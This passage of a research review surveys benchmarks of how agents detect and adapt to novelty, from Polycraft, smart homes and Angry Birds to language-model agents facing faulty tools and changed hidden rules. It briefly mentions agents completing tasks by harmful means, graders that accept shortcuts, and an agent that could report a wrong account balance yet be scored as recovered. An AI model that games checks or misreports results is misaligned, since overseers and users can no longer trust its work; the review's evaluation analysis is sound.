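Goel and colleagues measured only detection for this version, because its alarms don't describe what is new. The agent needs statements such as "there is a fence beside the tree" or "breaking the tap gives rubber" to make a new plan, and it can't derive them from a reconstruction error of 0.3.

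The alarm was also less reliable on novelties from an outside team. In a separate test, the threshold was set so that 95% of alarms were correct on novelties the team knew about, but 85.1% were correct on the outside team's novelties. The detector caught more of the outside team's novelties, but its false-alarm rate on ordinary tasks rose from 19% to 30%.

In *NovelCraft*, Feeney, Schneider and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of detection more closely, using images from the same pogo stick task. The new object in these images may be small, far away or half hidden, as it often is for a moving robot, whereas most image tests show one large object in the middle of the picture. They left out images in which the new object filled less than 1% of the picture.

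Of the five detectors tested, NDCC, which scores an image by its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known class, had the best AUROC, 0.745. With its threshold set to catch 95% of novel images, however, it also flagged 91% of ordinary ones. The best detector at that catch rate flagged 78% of ordinary images, and two flagged every image. With the threshold set so that 80% of alarms would be correct if a quarter of images were novel, no detector caught more than 3% of the novel images.

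Detectors did better when they could use a whole task and combine the images with the game's text. One such detector caught 75% of the tasks that contained a novelty, after an average of about 13 images, and 95% of its alarms were correct. But most of the test tasks contained a novelty. If only one task in 100 did, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

Feeney and colleagues also tested whether a system could sort images into groups, so that it would recognise a new object the next time. The best method put 84% of images from familiar classes in the right group but only 42% of images from new ones. Many of the new objects ended up in the group for ordinary scenes.

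### Changes in a home

SAIL-ON also tested agents outside Minecraft. In *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, Holder, Eaves and colleagues used data from four real homes with motion, door, light and temperature sensors. The system, OTACON, has to work out from the sensors what the resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping.

OTACON builds a statistical model of ordinary days and calculates how surprising each new reading is:

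surprisal = −log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of reading x under the model. It reports a novelty when the general level of surprisal shifts, then retrains its activity classifier on data from after the shift. Retraining over a harmless change could lower its accuracy, so it retrains only if accuracy has already suffered.

Each trial covered 200 days, with a lasting change somewhere between day 30 and day 50. There were eight kinds of change and 90 trials of each. The last column compares OTACON's accuracy after the change with the accuracy of an ordinary classifier before it:

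| Change | Correctly detected | False alarms | Average delay when detected | Relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra sensors | 17% | 0% | 103 days | 104% |
| Sensors off in one room | 17% | 1% | 95 days | 105% |
| Daily life speeds up | 22% | 0% | 48 days | 106% |
| Cold sets off motion sensors | 57% | 11% | 37 days | 116% |
| Resident appears to go out more often | 87% | 0% | 19 days | 111% |
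| Another resident's behaviour mixed in | 90% | 2% | 7 days | 118% |
| Visitors | 91% | 9% | 1 day | 92% |
| Routine shifts over time | 94% | 3% | 14 days | 94% |

As in Polycraft, detecting a change and performing well after it did not always go together. OTACON missed most of the changes to the sensors, but they did little harm. It usually detected visitors within about a day, but accuracy still stayed below the original level. Figures above 100% don't always mean that a change helped, because OTACON's classifier was better tuned than the ordinary one from the start.

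Detecting a change helped when the change mattered. When there were visitors in the home, OTACON was about 1.5 times as accurate as the ordinary classifier, which never retrained. It also raised far fewer false alarms than two standard methods for detecting changes in data. Even after tuning, one of those methods raised a false alarm in at least 76% of trials for every kind of change.

Holder and colleagues also tested a system that retrained every day without trying to detect novelty. It handled most of the changes about as well as OTACON, but it received correct labels from the beginning, while OTACON received them only after reporting a novelty. Constant retraining may therefore be a reasonable substitute for detection where correct labels are easy to get and mistakes do little harm. Neither system could affect the home, so the study measured how well they reinterpreted the data but did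 not test whether they could choose a safe action.

### Angry Birds and Monopoly

HYDRA is an agent from the programme that plays Angry Birds, a game about firing birds from a slingshot at pigs. *NovelGym* (2024) describes it as built around a planner that isn't specific to any one game, and Holder and colleagues add that it can diagnose and revise its own model of the world. The same approach suits CartPole, the pole-balancing task. If the pole falls faster than the model predicts, an agent can try different values for gravity until its predictions match what it observes. The corrected value describes the change in a form the agent's planner can use directly, provided the model can represent the cause.

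*NovPhy* (2023) tests agents and people on 40 altered versions of Angry Birds. The researchers told all seven learning agents when the novelty appeared, so these agents' results measure only how well they adapted to it. Testing adaptation separately is legitimate, and DARPA's rules allowed for agents that needed such a hint. But these scores aren't comparable with scores from Polycraft, where the agent had to notice the change itself.

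USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020) reports that a team from the University of Southern California and Purdue University, with $1.2 million from DARPA, planned to teach an agent Monopoly and then change the rules. Holder and colleagues list *RAPid-Learn*, the method behind Goel and colleagues' learner, among the systems tested on Monopoly. A board game is a useful complement to the visual tests because a new rule about rent, for instance, leaves the board looking the same, so the agent can discover the change only from what happens when it plays.

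### Language-model agents in changed worlds

Newer tests use language models, which start with far more general knowledge than the SAIL-ON agents had. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on tasks that involved software tools, such as booking travel or managing files. In most of the 1,920 trials, one tool went wrong once. It timed out, disappeared, rejected a familiar input or returned a plausible but wrong value.

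The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials in which Kraishan had introduced no fault, sometimes because the software produced a real error. If the models would have reported a problem in the same share of wrong-value trials even without the wrong value, then the wrong value prompted a report in only about 44% of the remaining trials. Asking the models to check each result made no difference.

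Kraishan scored agents separately on noticing faults, changing the plan and recovering. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than similar models that don't, but changed their plans 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates were about the same, and a single success rate would have hidden these differences. The models were fairly small or old, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may notice more.

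Although the models often missed wrong values, these did not clearly reduce recovery either, perhaps partly because of how recovery was measured. The measure compares the software's final state with its state after a run without faults, so an assistant that leaves the files correct but tells its user the wrong account balance would count as having recovered.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell what has changed. The model chooses one of four actions in each of a series of invented cases from finance, healthcare, cybersecurity or manufacturing. A hidden rule determines which action is best, and the model can try cases of its own to discover the rule. Partway through, without warning, the rule stops using one factor, starts using another and reverses the effect of a third.

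The decision score below is 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. The change score combines how many of the real changes the model identified with how many of its claims were right:

| Model | Decision score | Change score | Average number of cases tried |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | 63.7 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 47.6 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.9 | 44.5 | 113 |
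| Qwen3.8 27B | 37.7 | 25.9 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 10.0 | 23 |

Models that identified the change more accurately also made better decisions, the reverse of the pattern across categories in Polycraft. The results probably differ because understanding a novelty helps when it matters to the task. Wang and colleagues made sure that every change altered the best action in some cases, whereas the Polycraft agent could ignore many changes and still make its pogo stick.

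Trying informative cases mattered more than trying many, since DeepSeek's model tried the most cases and came third. When Wang and colleagues let models keep a record of past cases and results, without having to seek out the evidence themselves, the average decision score rose by 9.4 points. Leaving the rule unchanged raised the score by 6.2 points.

Singh and colleagues, whose altered computer tasks were discussed earlier, measured each stage of the agents' responses on the first of their three task collections. GPT-5.5 recognised the change in 80.6% of runs, diagnosed it in 78.5% and revised its approach in 77.5%. Grok 4.20 recognised it almost as often, in 80.0%, but diagnosed it in only 55.3% and revised its approach in 47.1%. GPT-5.5 completed 74.5% of the altered tasks and Grok 4.20 completed 35.5%, a difference that a test of detection alone would not have revealed.

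GPT-5.5 also did the labelling, so the labels may favour its own runs. This doesn't affect the gap in task success, because fixed scripts marked the tasks. When told what had changed, models recovered an average of 71.7% of their lost success.

Training on tasks set in altered worlds also helped. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on ordinary tasks, its success rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on ordinary test tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on altered ones. When half of the training tasks were altered, success on altered test tasks reached 27.6%, with almost no loss on ordinary ones.

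### What the tests leave out

None of these tests scores the agent's assessment of risk:

| Test | Detection | Description | Risk | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goel and colleagues, Polycraft | Yes | No | No | Task success |
| Holder and colleagues, homes | Yes | No | No | Accuracy after retraining |
| Kraishan, faulty tools | Yes | No | No | New plan, recovery |
| Wang and colleagues, hidden rules | Only through description | Yes | No | Quality of decisions |
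| Singh and colleagues, altered computers | Yes | Diagnosis | No | New plan, task success |

Singh and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may complete a task by doing something harmful. Hazard-recognition tests such as Cui and colleagues' assess recognition of the hazard separately from the agent's response, but they don't measure whether the agent noticed that something was new.

In a simulator, testers could directly score an agent's risk estimates. Before the agent acts, they would ask it for the probability that each available action will cause harm. They would then run every action from the same saved moment and compare the outcomes with the estimates. One common score is the squared error, (p − h)², where p is the stated probability and h is 1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a collision happens, an agent that gave it a 5% chance scores 0.90, and one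 that gave it a 60% chance scores 0.16. Testers could also use these runs to calculate the agent's regret, which is how much worse its chosen action turned out than the best one available.

A fair test would also find out which step lets the agent down. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a method for diagnosing failures in software agents, starts from the observation that a failed task doesn't explain its own cause. One way to locate the cause is to supply the correct result of each step in turn, as Singh and colleagues did with descriptions. With invented figures, the results might be:

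| What the testers tell the agent | Task success |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40% |
| Something has changed | 45% |
| What has changed | 70% |
| How risky each action is | 78% |
| Which action to take | 90% |

Each row includes the information in the rows above it. A perfect detector would add only 5 points for this agent, and a perfect description would add another 25. The agent loses the last 10 points because it sometimes knows the right action but can't carry it out.

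The mix of novelties matters as much as the scoring. Some should be harmless and some helpful, so that an agent can't do well by treating everything new as a threat. Most tasks should contain no novelty, so that false alarms have a realistic effect. The tasks also have to remain possible, and the program that marks them must not accept shortcuts. *ProbeAgent* identifies impossible tasks and accepted shortcuts as common reasons that agent tests mislead.

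Testers should credit an agent for handling a novelty even if it doesn't announce that it has found one. Goel and colleagues' agent missed some novelties because it put its task first, as its designers intended. Testers should also run each agent several times and report the first encounter with a novelty separately from later ones, because an average over 40 tasks can hide a disastrous first attempt.
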